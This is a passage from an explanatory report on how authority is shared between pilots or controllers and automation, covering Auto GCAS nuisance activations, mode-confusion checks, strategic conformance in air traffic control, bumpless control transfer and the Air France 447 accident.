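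| Almost at V1, when only the machine can start to stop in time | L_DP ≤ L_TP, with no fixed place for L_AS | It depends |
| Almost at V1, when neither can start to stop in time | L_AS ≤ L_DP ≤ L_TP | The machine |

Far below V1, the pilot should have authority even though they may be slow or mistaken. This is probably because there is plenty of runway left, so a delay does little harm, and the pilot may recognise a false alert that the machine would act on. Once it is too late to stop, the safe choice is to continue, and the remaining danger is that the pilot tries to stop anyway.

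The third row is the most surprising. Only the machine is fast enough to stop the aircraft, but it may be stopping for a false alert, so its speed alone does not justify giving it authority. Whether it should have authority also depends on how reliable the sensor is, how often pilots hesitate and how serious each mistake would be.

Inagaki also found that showing a direct "Go" or "Abort" message in the cockpit could in theory remove the machine's advantage in the last row, making all three expected losses equal. He and his colleagues tested this in a simulator of a two-engine aircraft. The messages helped people decide correctly but did not fully replace the computer's authority to act. Some people still overran the runway when they had full authority, while there were no overruns when the computer could take over and continue the takeoff. Inagaki's lecture does not say how many overruns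 occurred, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

Inagaki reached a similar conclusion for cars from a computer simulation of emergency braking. He compared a car that only alerted the driver, one that braked if the driver did not respond to the alert, and one that braked as soon as it gave the alert. The alert-only design led to significantly more accidents than either of the others. However, the model assumed that drivers become less vigilant when automation works well, which favours automatic braking. Inagaki also reports accidents but not needless braking, so the simulation gives little evidence about which design drivers would accept.

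Auto GCAS takes over when a pilot who has not started to recover has almost no time left to do so, a situation like the one in the last row of the takeoff analysis. This timing makes its authority easier to justify than that of a system that intervenes while the pilot still has time to think.

### How nuisance can outweigh protection

A system's real protection is roughly the share of crashes it prevents when on, multiplied by the share of the time pilots leave it on. Two invented systems show the effect:

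| | Crashes prevented when on | Time switched off | Crashes prevented overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, cautious trigger | 98% | 20% | 0.98 × 0.80 = 78% |
| Late trigger | 90% | 2% | 0.90 × 0.98 = 88% |

The system that performs worse in tests saves more people because pilots switch off the more cautious one too often. The cautious system would save as many only if pilots switched it off no more than 10 percent of the time. This is why "do not impede" ranks above "avoid collision".

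The calculation assumes that pilots are equally likely to switch the system off in safe and dangerous flying. But they would probably do so where it bothers them most, close to the ground, so the true loss of protection could be greater. LeClair and colleagues say this happens in general aviation, where operators often ignore or disable terrain warnings that sound too often.

### The FAA's evaluation for light aircraft

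The FAA-funded study *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) measured both protection and nuisance in one system. NASA developed the software, and engineers tuned it for the Cessna 172, a common four-seat aircraft. The software picks whichever of the three escape manoeuvres for light aircraft remains usable longest.

To measure protection, the researchers simulated 64,493 flights over about 2,500 square miles of southern California, part of it flat and part mountainous. They randomly varied the starting position, speed, bank angle, rate of climb or descent, and wind. One autopilot flew the simulated aircraft toward the ground, and a second flew the recovery when the system triggered it. The system activated 49,804 times, and the aircraft avoided the ground in 98.45 percent of those cases.

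The other 771 cases ended in a crash. Many were in steep mountains or near the stalling speed, where a Cessna can climb or turn very little. Left turns succeeded less often than right turns (96.61 versus 98.78 percent), probably because the software predicted them less accurately. The overall failure rate of 1.55 percent is about fifteen times the one in 1,000 that LeClair and colleagues would tolerate, although random dives in mountains are not a representative sample of real emergencies.

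To test for nuisance takeovers, the researchers ran the software on recordings of real flights to see whether it would have taken over. They collected the position and speed data that Cessna 172s broadcast through a system called ADS-B while flying around Van Nuys airport in Los Angeles between January and April 2021. After removing incomplete records, they had 8,241 flight segments totaling 3,377 flight hours.

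It would have done so at least once in 34.05 percent of the segments. There were 6,757 activations, or about two per flight hour. Most occurred near airports, and training flights had the most. A common cause was the touch-and-go, in which a pilot lands and immediately takes off again. The software already blocked activations inside a rectangle around each known runway, which cut the number in the March data from 3,482 to 1,819, but aircraft often triggered it just outside the rectangle.

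The researchers judged several of the activations to be warranted on one training flight, in which the pilot practised emergency landings away from any recorded runway. The data also lacked bank angle, which ADS-B does not report, so the team had to estimate it from the flight path, without accounting for wind. In a small number of flights, an error in the broadcast altitude made the aircraft seem to plunge toward the ground.

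Even so, these problems are unlikely to account for a rate of two per hour. LeClair and colleagues describe "low nuisance" in 61.3 hours of flight tests with another release of the same NASA software. At the Van Nuys rate, there would have been more than 120 activations in that time. The releases differed, the test aircraft had full sensor data, and test pilots fly differently from students practising landings. It is not clear which of these explains the gap, and LeClair and colleagues do not give a nuisance rate that would allow a direct comparison.

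The simulations suggest that the software activated early partly because it underestimated how far the aircraft would clear the ground. In most recoveries the aircraft stayed well above the 50-foot buffer, so the software could have waited longer. Earlier tests by the same team had found that the aircraft flew higher than the software predicted. The software's compressed terrain map also placed the ground about 15 feet too high in the area tested, because the designers had, for safety, allowed the map to overstate the ground's height but not understate it.

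Each of these choices protects the aircraft, but together they use up a lot of time in a slow one. A light aircraft approaching a runway might descend at 500 feet per minute, taking six seconds to descend 50 feet. The fighter in the earlier example would descend that far in about 0.15 seconds. A buffer that a fighter pilot would never notice can therefore cause a needless takeover during a light aircraft's normal landing.

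Hook and colleagues conclude that the system leans toward high protection and high nuisance, and that designers may need to give up some protection to improve the balance. The invented figures above suggest that doing so could save more lives. However, the study did not measure how often pilots would switch the system off, so it cannot show how much protection to give up.

### A proposal for a nuisance-free design

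Altunkaya and Özkol try to avoid that trade-off by removing the step that predicts the whole recovery path. Their controller uses a control barrier function, which limits how quickly the aircraft may approach the ground based on its current state. The controller adjusts the timing and strength of the recovery for pitch, bank and airspeed, using settings the researchers optimised in advance. A separate function keeps the commands within the limits for angle of attack, g load and bank.

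In 850 random dives, a simulated F-16 using the design avoided the ground 849 times, or 99.88 percent, with no reported nuisance activations. With one failure in 850 runs, the true failure rate for such dives could still be as high as about 0.6 percent. The nuisance result depends on the designers' own mathematical definition of nuisance, which the controller was built to satisfy. No pilots took part, so testing whether they agree with that definition would require something like the original comfort-limit flights.

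## How an operator can tell what the machine will do next

When the machine takes over at the last moment, even an alert pilot has no time to work out what the aircraft is doing, so the pilot has to know beforehand. If the machine can take very few actions, the pilot can learn them all on the ground. A good display can show the pilot what the machine is about to do. And if the machine behaves as the pilot would, the pilot can predict its actions from what they would do themselves.

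An operator can mostly tell what the machine will do if it has only a few possible actions, and a live cue shows when it will act. Designing the machine to act as operators do may help them predict both, provided that operators behave consistently enough for a machine to copy them.

An operator can tell what the machine will do next without knowing why. Endsley (2018), in *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, distinguishes predictability (what the machine will do next), understandability (what it is doing now), and transparency (why it is doing it). Other researchers use "transparency" more loosely. Lyons and colleagues apply the word to a symbol that shows when Auto GCAS is about to act, while a NASA team applied it to the reasons a flight-planning program gave for its advice. Two studies of "transparency" may therefore have measured different things.

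### Knowing the actions but not the state

An F-16 pilot knows that a takeover will be a wings-level pull-up, but also needs to know whether it will happen. Auto GCAS disables itself when it cannot verify its data, so the same dive may or may not trigger a pull-up. Engineers use the term "mode" for a state that determines how a machine responds to a given input. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu write in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* that operators who lose track of the mode may take an inappropriate action or omit a necessary one.

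Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann devised a test for this problem in *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (2002). The analyst writes down the machine as a set of states and the events that move it from one to another. The analyst then writes down the operator's model in the same form, using only what the manual teaches and the display shows. Starting both together, the analyst applies every possible sequence of events and records each pair of machine state and operator belief that can occur. The analyst looks for these faults:

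- In an error state, the operator believes that the machine is in one mode when it is in another.
- In a blocking state, the operator could make the machine change mode but has no way of knowing it.
- In an augmenting state, the operator expects to be able to make a change that the machine will not make.

A hypothetical ground-collision system shows how the test works. The system has three states: armed with terrain data, armed without terrain data, and recovering. It can pull up only if it has the data, even when the pilot presses a button to start the recovery early. The panel has a single "armed" light, which stays on with or without the data. According to the manual, the system will pull up at the last moment whenever the light is on, or sooner if the pilot presses the button. The pilot's model therefore has only two states, armed and recovering.

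| Event | Machine's state | Pilot's belief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aircraft takes off with its map loaded | Armed with data | Armed | The two match |
| The terrain data drop out | Armed without data | Armed | Augmenting state: the pilot expects the button to work, but it will not |
| The aircraft dives to the last moment for a pull-up | Armed without data | Recovering | Error state: the pilot expects a pull-up that never comes |

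In the last row, a pilot who trusts the light may wait for the machine and lose height that the aircraft can no longer spare. The same system would have a blocking state if a switch on the stick could stop a recovery but the manual did not mention the switch, because the pilot would not know that he or she could override the machine.

A better manual would not solve the problem with the light. Suppose it explained that "armed" covers two states. The pilot would know that the machine might not act, but would still be unable to tell which state it was in. The fault is in the display, and a short condition shows why. Let d(s) be what the display shows in state s, and let δ(s, e) be the state that follows when event e happens in s. The pilot can predict the display's next reading if, for any two states p and q and every event e,

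d(p) = d(q) implies d(δ(p, e)) = d(δ(q, e))

The condition requires that states that look the same now still look the same after the same event. Here p is armed with data, q is armed without data, and e is the arrival of the last moment for a pull-up. Both states show the same light, but e triggers a recovery in p and does nothing in q, so the condition fails.

The remedy is to replace the single light with two. A green "armed" light now comes on only when the system has terrain data, and an amber "no terrain" light replaces it when the data drop out. This adds a third state to the pilot's model of the system, so the pilot's belief now matches the system's actual state in every case. When the amber light is on, the pilot knows that the button will do nothing and that the aircraft will not pull up unless the pilot does it.

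Designers need separate lights only for internal differences that affect the pilot. If the software switched to an equally good backup map, it would pull up in the same way at the same time, so one light could safely cover both maps. Extra lights would make the important one harder to notice.

Endsley lists questions an operator needs to answer before deciding how far to trust automation at a given moment. They include whether the automation is working, whether it is getting good data, and whether it is within the conditions its designers programmed it for. The single "armed" light indicates at most whether the automation is working.

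### What a formal check can prove

Degani and Heymann applied their method to pilots' use of an autopilot on a commercial aircraft. Software can do much of this work through model checking, which searches every state a model can reach and prints the steps that lead to any fault. Bolton and colleagues describe how analysts checked whether a user of a medical syringe pump could get from each of its 54 interface states to every other one. That makes 2,862 routes, far more than most teams would try by hand.

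The number of states can grow too large even for a computer to check. A machine with 20 independent on/off settings has more than a million possible combinations, before the analyst adds the operator's beliefs. Continuous quantities such as speed are harder still to check. Bolton and colleagues found in their review that the techniques then available could handle no more than about half a dozen continuous variables. The Auto GCAS trigger depends on several such variables and on the terrain. A formal check is therefore well suited to testing whether a pilot can tell that the system is armed, but much less suited to testing whether the pilot can tell exactly when it will act.

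The proof also applies only to the models. If pilots believe something different from what the manual teaches, the analyst may find no fault in a system that confuses them. The amber light in the example removes the error state in the model, but a pilot who is looking at a target may not see it.

The US regulation 14 CFR 25.1302(c) requires cockpit equipment in large transport aircraft to behave in a "predictable and unambiguous" way wherever its behaviour matters to operation, though it does not prescribe Degani and Heymann's test. The equipment must also let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task. The single "armed" light would have trouble meeting this standard, because the same indication can precede a rescue or a crash.

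The rule requires equipment that qualified crew members trained in its use can operate safely, so predictability depends partly on what the manufacturer tells them. Many 737 MAX pilots had never heard of MCAS, so they could not have predicted what it would do, however simple its logic. The rule does not cover fighters or small aircraft such as the Cessna 172.

### The chevrons on the head-up display

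An F-16 pilot in a dive cannot work out exactly when Auto GCAS will take over, so the designers put a cue on the head-up display, the transparent screen in front of the pilot. Lyons and colleagues describe two chevrons, or arrow shapes, that move toward each other and meet as the aircraft nears a possible crash. Test pilots told them that the chevrons made it easier to anticipate what the system would do.

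The chevrons show how close an automatic takeover is and how quickly it is approaching, without requiring the pilot to respond. A pilot who is about to pull out of a practice attack can watch them move together and then separate again. A horn, by contrast, is either on or off, and it has to sound early enough for a person to react.

The chevrons probably also help pilots learn when the system would step in. Real takeovers are so rare that most pilots will never need one, but the chevrons appear during ordinary dives. Each time, the pilot can compare the system's timing with their own without going through a takeover.

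The chevrons can't help an unconscious pilot, and a disoriented one may not notice them. They are also a poor check on the system itself, because they probably use the same terrain map as the takeover. If so, a hill missing from the map would trigger neither.

Lyons and colleagues worry that pilots might use the chevrons to fly lower or take greater risks, because the chevrons make them more aware of how close they are to the ground. The system's design assumes that pilots will keep flying as they did before they had it. Lyons and colleagues call for research on whether pilots change how they fly in this way, but they do not report any pilot doing so.

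If Auto GCAS stopped 98 of every 100 crashes of this kind, pilots emboldened by the chevrons would have to get into about 50 times as many deadly dives to cancel the benefit, which seems unlikely. But the 98 percent comes from past accidents, in which pilots were not relying on the chevrons. Pilots who did rely on them would be trusting the map and sensors in dives where they had previously kept a margin of their own, and the system might prevent a smaller share of those crashes. The chevrons are still probably worth having, because without them an alert pilot would have little sign of a takeover until the aircraft began to roll.

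### Machines that solve problems as the operator would

Test pilots said they trusted Auto GCAS partly because its manoeuvre was familiar. They had also seen the system work reliably, so their comments can't show how much familiarity alone contributed to their trust. A European project on air traffic control separated the effects of familiarity and reliability more cleanly.

Controllers had resisted some earlier software that suggested ways to keep aircraft apart, possibly in part because it solved problems differently from how they did. Westin, Hilburn and Borst point out in *Mismatches between Automation and Human Strategies* that a previous project had tried to build software around controllers' methods, but its developers could never be sure that the software's solution matched what a particular controller would do. Their own project, MUFASA (Multidimensional Framework for Advanced SESAR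 Automation), avoided this difficulty by recording controllers' solutions and later presenting them to the same controllers as a computer's advice. The researchers took the idea from a 1987 experiment suggesting that people find more fault with a machine than with themselves, even when the "machine" is a disguised replay of their own work.

"Strategic conformance" is the degree to which a machine's apparent way of solving a problem matches the operator's. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) reports the main experiment, in which sixteen air traffic controllers from Shannon in Ireland took part. Westin describes them as experienced, although they averaged only two and a half years in the job and three were still finishing their training.

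In the first week, the controllers worked through two-minute simulations, each with two aircraft on course to pass too close to each other. They could change either aircraft's heading or speed. The researchers built four traffic scenarios and made four versions of each by rotating the map and renaming the exit points, so that controllers would solve the same problem several times without recognising it.

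The researchers spent the next two weeks turning the recordings into advice. In the fourth week, the same controllers returned and used what they believed was an automated aid. Half of the advice replayed the controller's own solution. The other half came from a colleague who had solved the same conflict safely but differently, by choosing the other aircraft, another type of instruction or another direction. Controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each suggestion. The researchers told them the advice would always work but might not be the best available.

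| | Own solution | Colleague's solution | Busy traffic | Lighter traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% | 74.6% | 57.0% |
| Average time to respond | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds | 5.1 seconds | 5.7 seconds |

Controllers more often accepted advice that matched their own solution, and the difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.005). They also responded to it a second sooner and rated their agreement higher. But acceptance rose by almost as much in busy traffic, even though the advice was no more familiar. Westin suggests that controllers under time pressure did not fully evaluate what they accepted. An operator may therefore accept advice because it resembles their own thinking or because they lack the time to evaluate it.

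The quality of the advice may also explain part of the difference. Westin acknowledges that some solutions to these conflicts were arguably better than others, for example because they kept an aircraft closer to its route. If most controllers had chosen the better solution, a contrasting one from a colleague would more often have been worse, and controllers might have rejected it for that reason.

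### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

Controllers rejected 64 of the 256 suggestions that replayed their own solutions, and said afterwards that they had not recognised the replays. To explain this, Westin, Borst and Hilburn ran a follow-up with 14 Swedish controllers, reported in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*. They considered whether controllers were biased against machines, whether the display made the advice hard to understand, and whether controllers changed their minds.

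To test for bias, five experienced controllers were told that some of the advice came from another controller and some from automation. They accepted 19 of the 20 suggestions, so acceptance rates could hardly differ between the two labels. Some admitted accepting advice they disagreed with. In a questionnaire, they rated the supposedly human solutions as closer to their own way of working, even though the solutions were the same under both labels. The sample was very small, but the result suggests that how closely advice seems to match an operator's own way of working may depend partly on whether the operator thinks it came from a person or a machine.

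Nine trainees tested the display. They found one version easier to understand, but it did not change how often they accepted advice. They accepted 14 of the 18 suggestions that matched their own style (77.8 percent) and 12 of the 18 that did not (66.7 percent), a difference that was not statistically significant. This is very weak support for the earlier finding, which Westin and colleagues say they replicated.

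Inconsistency looks like a better explanation. All 14 controllers had solved the same conflict four times without advice, and whether they were consistent depended on how the researchers described the solution. Eleven always used the same strategy, with seven sending the aircraft they were controlling behind the other one and four sending it in front. The other three did both. Most controllers varied the details, and only three of the 14 always turned the same aircraft to the right.

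Replaying a controller's earlier solution could conflict with what the same controller wants the next time. This inconsistency also limits how well people can predict a machine from their own habits. A controller might correctly expect the machine to pass one aircraft behind the other, but still not know which aircraft it would turn.

Auto GCAS avoids much of this problem because it copies a procedure the Air Force teaches to every fighter pilot, rather than an individual's style. Westin thinks such uniformity may suit cockpits better than personalised automation does. Personalisation has a drawback even in air traffic control, because a controller taking over from a colleague has to understand what the colleague's software has been doing.

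The MUFASA experiments measured whether controllers accepted advice, but did not test whether they could predict it. The faster responses suggest that familiar solutions were easier to recognise, but recognising a solution on the screen is easier than predicting it. The researchers could have tested prediction by stopping the simulation before each suggestion and asking the controller what the machine would propose.

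Westin warns that matching a system to its user can increase acceptance and trust regardless of how well the system performs. Such a system would give a controller with a bad habit advice that repeated the habit, and the controller would probably find it convincing.

Westin and colleagues suggest using resemblance mainly when a system is new. The machine would copy the controller at first, then gradually move toward better solutions as trust grew. This might help with a problem they identify, that people may not use a machine until they trust it but may not trust it until they have used it. But the machine would change its behaviour just as the controller had learned to expect it, so designers would gain acceptance by making the machine less predictable.

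### What an explanation adds

Designers can also have a machine give its reasons. Sadler, Battiste and colleagues tested this in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, using a NASA program called the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner, which recommends an airport when an aircraft cannot land at its planned destination. Twelve airline pilots each acted as a ground operator responsible for several flights at once. Each pilot worked through six scenarios under time pressure and had to divert six aircraft in each.

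The researchers varied how much explanation the pilots received. At the lowest level, the planner recommended an airport and runway and gave basic facts about them. At the middle level, it added the probability that the aircraft would land on its first attempt. At the highest level, it also gave reasons for that estimate, such as conditions on the route or the approach. Pilots could look up the underlying data at every level. For half the aircraft, the best option had a success probability of at least 80 percent, and for the other half it was between 40 and 65 percent.

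Trust, which the pilots rated on a seven-item questionnaire, increased with the amount of explanation. Checking fell. Pilots who saw only the recommendation looked at the weather reports or approach charts behind it 62 to 65 percent of the time. With either of the fuller explanations, they did so 28 to 44 percent of the time. The researchers also recorded how often pilots looked into other airports:

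| | Recommendation only | With probability | With probability and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk aircraft | 74% | 38% | 37% |
| High-risk aircraft | 73% | 76% | 78% |

How much pilots checked or explored seems to have depended almost entirely on the probability. Adding the reasons made no significant difference to either, although trust was highest when pilots had them. When the probability was poor, pilots kept looking for a better airport. They seem to have believed the planner's estimate of the risk without believing that it had found the best option. This is an example of what Lee and See call functional specificity, since the pilots trusted one of the planner's functions more than another.

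The amount of explanation had no statistically significant effect on how often pilots agreed with the planner, although the paper's abstract also says that they agreed more often when it explained more. Pilots followed between 73 and 95 percent of the recommendations, depending on the condition.

The experiment also cannot show whether the added trust was justified. The planner always recommended the option it calculated to be safest, and the researchers did not plant bad recommendations for the pilots to catch, so checking less saved time without apparent harm. If the planner had been using an old weather report, pilots who checked less would have been less likely to notice.

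Explaining advice also differs from helping an operator foresee an action. The pilot can read the flight planner's reasons before accepting or rejecting its recommendation. Auto GCAS acts without the pilot's approval, so an explanation that appeared with the pull-up would come too late to prepare the pilot for it.

An operator may be able to predict what a machine will do without understanding how it decides, or understand one decision without being able to predict the next. A fighter pilot can foresee a wings-level pull-up without understanding how the software compares the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain. A ground operator may read that the planner chose an airport for its long runway and light crosswind, yet be unable to guess its choice for the next aircraft, because the planner weighs about ten factors. One pilot in the NASA study suggested a different way for the planner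 to decide, but according to Sadler and colleagues, it was in effect the method the planner already used.

Sadler and colleagues draw on a model by Chen and colleagues that separates what a machine is doing, why it is doing it and what will happen next. When time is short, an operator may need only the first and last, because reading the reasons could delay a decision. In a fighter, the pull-up would be over before the pilot had finished reading them. Reasons are more useful in training before a flight or debriefing afterwards, when the pilot has time to work out what the system would do in the next dive.

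## Passing control without a jolt or a surprise

A pilot who can foresee what a machine will do still has to take the controls back from it. In the U.S. Air Force's ideal of a "seamless" transition, the aircraft doesn't lurch as control passes, and the pilot knows that control has passed and what state the aircraft is in. Engineers have a dependable method for making the transition smooth, but keeping the pilot informed is harder.

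### Matching the commands

An aircraft lurches if the outgoing and incoming controllers are commanding different things when control switches. Suppose an autopilot is holding the elevator, the tail surface that pitches the nose, at 4 degrees nose-up, and a second controller would hold it at 1 degree in the same conditions. If the system switches directly from one to the other, the elevator jumps 3 degrees and the nose drops.

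In a bumpless transfer, the incoming controller starts from the outgoing one's command. The software measures the gap between the two commands at the switch, adds it to the new controller's command, and then fades it out. If b is the gap, t the time since the switch and T the length of the fade:

command = new controller's own command + b × (1 − t ÷ T)

With a gap of 3 degrees and a fade of two seconds, the elevator moves like this:

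| Time since the switch | Direct switch | Bumpless transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1.0° | 4.0° |
| 0.5 s | 1.0° | 3.25° |
| 1 s | 1.0° | 2.5° |
| 2 s | 1.0° | 1.0° |

Many controllers keep a running correction in memory. Designers can prevent a jolt at handover by setting that correction so that the controller's first command matches the last command before it took over.

Nobody can preset a pilot's hand in this way, so an autopilot has to leave the aircraft in trim, meaning that the aircraft will hold its path with little or no force on the controls. Otherwise the control wheel pulls away as soon as the pilot takes hold of it.

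Auto GCAS also doesn't have time for a fade. In the earlier example of a 30-degree dive, a two-second fade into the pull-up would delay its effect by about a second on average, adding roughly 100 metres to the 230 needed for recovery. The system has to take over abruptly, and an alert pilot can also tell from the sudden roll that it has. Smoothness matters more when the system gives control back.

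### What the rule limits

The US regulation on autopilots for large transport aircraft, eCFR's *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system*, limits transients, which are disturbances in the controls or flight path that neither the crew's inputs nor outside conditions explain.

| Event | Largest transient allowed | What the crew may face |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging the system, or switching its mode or sensor | Minor | Little loss of safety margin, and actions well within their capabilities |
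| Disengagement in normal conditions | Minor | The same |
| Disengagement in rare conditions or after a failure | Significant | A large loss of safety margin and possibly non-fatal injuries on board, but no need for exceptional skill, alertness or strength |

The rule defines a disturbance by what the pilot must do about it rather than by a limit in degrees or g, so anyone applying it has to make assumptions about how an ordinary pilot reacts.

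The same rule requires that each pilot get a visual and an audible warning, distinct from all others, when the autopilot disengages. The cockpit must also show the current mode, any armed mode, and changes between modes. The position of a switch doesn't count as an indication. The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), which explains how manufacturers can comply, acknowledges that a change on the mode display may not be noticeable enough when the crew is busy.

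The FAA adopted this version in 2006, after many complaints about autopilots. An FAA notice in the Federal Register (1999) mentions hazardous out-of-trim conditions, manoeuvres that pilots would not normally expect, and flight manuals with too little information about what autopilots could and could not do.

A transition can meet all the limits on transients and still leave the pilot badly informed. Suppose ice on the right wing is rolling an aircraft to the right, and the autopilot is holding it level with 18 of the 20 available degrees of aileron (the ailerons are the wing surfaces that control roll). A bumpless transfer would leave the ailerons at 18 degrees. The warning sounds and the aircraft flies on smoothly, so the pilot can't tell from its motion that only 2 degrees remain to stop a further roll to the right.

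### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The French air accident investigation agency, the BEA, found in its 2012 final report that ice crystals had blocked the airspeed probes while the aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet. The measured speeds no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05, followed by the automatic thrust control. The captain was on his rest break. One of the two co-pilots took the controls and said so.

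At the same moment, the flight controls changed from "normal law" to "alternate law". In normal law, the computers stop the pilot from raising the angle of attack far enough to stall the wing. Alternate law removes that protection and makes the aircraft more sensitive in roll. In both laws, the aircraft roughly holds its vertical path if the pilot leaves the stick alone.

The aircraft rolled about 8 degrees to the right in the first two seconds. The pilot corrected the roll, but he also pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. He kept pulling for most of the descent, even though a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

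This was a manageable transition when judged by smoothness. An 8-degree roll is easy to correct, and the US rule would not count it as a transient to the extent that turbulence caused it. (The A330 entered service before the rule took its present form, so the accident does not test that version.) The crew also knew control had passed to them. They noticed they had lost their speed readings, and one of them read out the message about alternate law.

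The BEA concluded that the pilots never understood that the aircraft had stalled. In alternate law, a pull on the stick that would be harmless in normal law can stall the aircraft. A pilot may read the mode's name on a screen without connecting it to what his hand is doing. The stall warning made this worse. Below 60 knots, the system treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and silenced the warning, so when the pilot briefly lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning started again.

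The handover was survivable. On the earlier flights the BEA examined, Airbus crews lost their speed readings at high altitude and kept control. The BEA also found that the Air France co-pilots had no training in flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude with unreliable speeds. Even so, the design depended on a surprised crew working out the aircraft's state within seconds, which the Air France crew could not do.

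### Problems that stay hidden until the autopilot lets go

On the Air France flight, the trouble began suddenly. An autopilot can also mask trouble that has been building for a long time, because the better it compensates, the less the crew notices. This happened on the Boeing 747 that lost engine power near San Francisco in 1985.

Suppose the ice in the earlier example builds up slowly, so that the autopilot needs one more degree of aileron every minute. The aircraft flies straight for 20 minutes, until the ailerons reach their 20-degree limit and the autopilot disengages. If the ailerons then return to the centre, all 20 degrees of correction disappear at once, and the aircraft rolls just as the pilot takes over. An alert at 15 degrees would have given the crew five minutes to prepare.

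The FAA guidance calls such an alert "bark before bite". It suggests alerting the crew when the autopilot has held a roll or pitch command for a long time, or when the aircraft exceeds the autopilot's normal range of bank or pitch angles. The FAA prefers an autopilot to stay engaged when the aircraft is out of trim. If it must disengage, the alert should come early enough for the pilots to take over deliberately, with their hands already on the controls.

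Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2020), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, tested a way to time that alert using a quantity called capacity for maneuver. It measures how far a control command is from its saturation limit, the point beyond which the control surface cannot move. For a command u and a limit u_max:

reserve = 1 − |u| ÷ u_max

An aileron with a 20-degree limit has a reserve of 75 percent at 5 degrees, 25 percent at 15 degrees, and none at 20 degrees.

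In their first scheme, the pilot takes over when the reserve starts to change unusually fast. The trigger compares its rate of change with the rates recorded in normal flight:

F = (rate of change − normal average) ÷ (3 × normal standard deviation)

The pilot should take over when F, after some smoothing, reaches 1 in either direction. If the reserve's rate of change normally averages zero, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points per second, the trigger is a change of 6 points per second. A bird strike that damaged a control surface might well cause that. The slow ice uses up only 5 points per minute, so it would not set off the trigger before the ailerons ran out of reserve. The researchers were modelling sudden failures, but an alert for slow ones would also have to track how much reserve is left.

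The participants were an airline pilot with 2,600 flight hours and several university students. In the test of the takeover scheme, an autopilot kept a ball, which represented the aircraft's nose, inside a moving circle on a desktop screen until the simulated aircraft began to respond differently. In the harsher version, it responded 0.2 seconds late and more sluggishly. A sound then signalled the participant to take over the task with a joystick. The researchers varied the delay before the sound and randomised the moment of the failure. Each participant did the scored test only once, so that practice would not affect the result.

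In a second scheme, the pilot supervises and the autopilot keeps flying. The designer sets a softer limit below the physical one, and the pilot chooses a number, μ, that pulls the command back toward the softer limit:

command = (what the autopilot wants + μ × softer limit) ÷ (1 + μ)

If the autopilot wants 19 degrees and the softer limit is 15, the choice of μ has this effect:

| μ | Command | Reserve left |
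|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19° | 5% |
| 1 | 17° | 15% |
| 3 | 16° | 20% |

The aircraft then follows its intended path less closely, perhaps by climbing more slowly, but keeps more control for the next problem. The researchers tested this scheme on a model of an F-16 and report that using the reserve in these ways reduced tracking errors and left more control available.

The results support the idea that the timing of a handover affects how well a person copes with it, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the person understands the situation. In the takeover test, most participants were not pilots, and they had one simple task and a sound to signal when to start. In the supervisory scheme, a pilot with good awareness also gives the autopilot an estimate of how badly the controls are damaged, the kind of diagnosis a surprised crew finds hardest. Neither scheme is likely to have helped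 the Air France crew at the moment of disconnection, because the aircraft had lost its speed data and its controls were far from their limits.

### How Auto GCAS gives control back

Auto GCAS has only one manoeuvre, and by the time it returns control, the wings are level and the nose is up. The pilot therefore gets the aircraft back in much the same state every time. F-16 pilots can learn in training what to expect, whereas the Air France co-pilots had to work out what state their aircraft was in when they were given control.

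The system returns control without first confirming that the pilot is awake. The recovery in the example dive takes about 3.6 seconds, far less than the 28 seconds of incapacitation that Altunkaya and Özkol cite. A pilot who blacked out less than about 24 seconds before the takeover could still be unable to fly when the aircraft levels off.

The monitor keeps running after control returns to the pilot, so a new dive should trigger a new recovery. But a climbing aircraft with nobody flying it may slow to below the minimum speed at which Auto GCAS is allowed to act. Returning control to an unconscious pilot is safe only while the aircraft stays within the conditions in which the system can act.

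### Override, settings and the off switch

A pilot who disagrees with a machine may want to stop one action, change when it acts, or be rid of it altogether. These need separate controls, because they last for different lengths of time:

| Control | What it changes | How long it lasts | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | One intervention | Seconds | A disoriented pilot stops a recovery that was needed |
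| Mode or setting | When or how the machine acts | A phase of flight | The pilot forgets which one is selected |
| Off switch | Whether it acts at all | Until somebody turns it on again | The machine is off in a later emergency |

The FAA defines an override of a large aircraft's autopilot as an attempt to prevent, oppose or alter what the autopilot is doing without first disengaging it. The autopilot should disengage when a pilot clearly means to overpower it, but not when somebody bumps the control column while getting into the seat. A force of 25 pounds has proved a suitable threshold on some aircraft, except during the approach. If a pilot pushes steadily with less force than that, the automatic trim should not work against the pilot, because the aircraft could pitch violently when the pilot lets go or the autopilot disengages. This kind of conflict occurred between the crew and the autopilot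 at Nagoya in 1994.

Stick force is a poor cancel signal for a system that rescues unconscious pilots. A 180-pound person's arm weighs about 9 pounds, and effectively 45 pounds in a 5 g pull-up. Depending on how it rested on the stick, a limp arm could exceed a 25-pound threshold and cancel the rescue. A switch that the pilot has to press deliberately would avoid this, though a disoriented pilot could still press it.

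Settings let pilots adapt a machine to the mission. F-22 pilots, for example, choose the minimum altitude for their version of the system. But a pilot who forgets having set a low minimum will expect the system to step in earlier than it does. The regulation therefore requires the active mode to be shown on displays, not just by the position of the selector switch.

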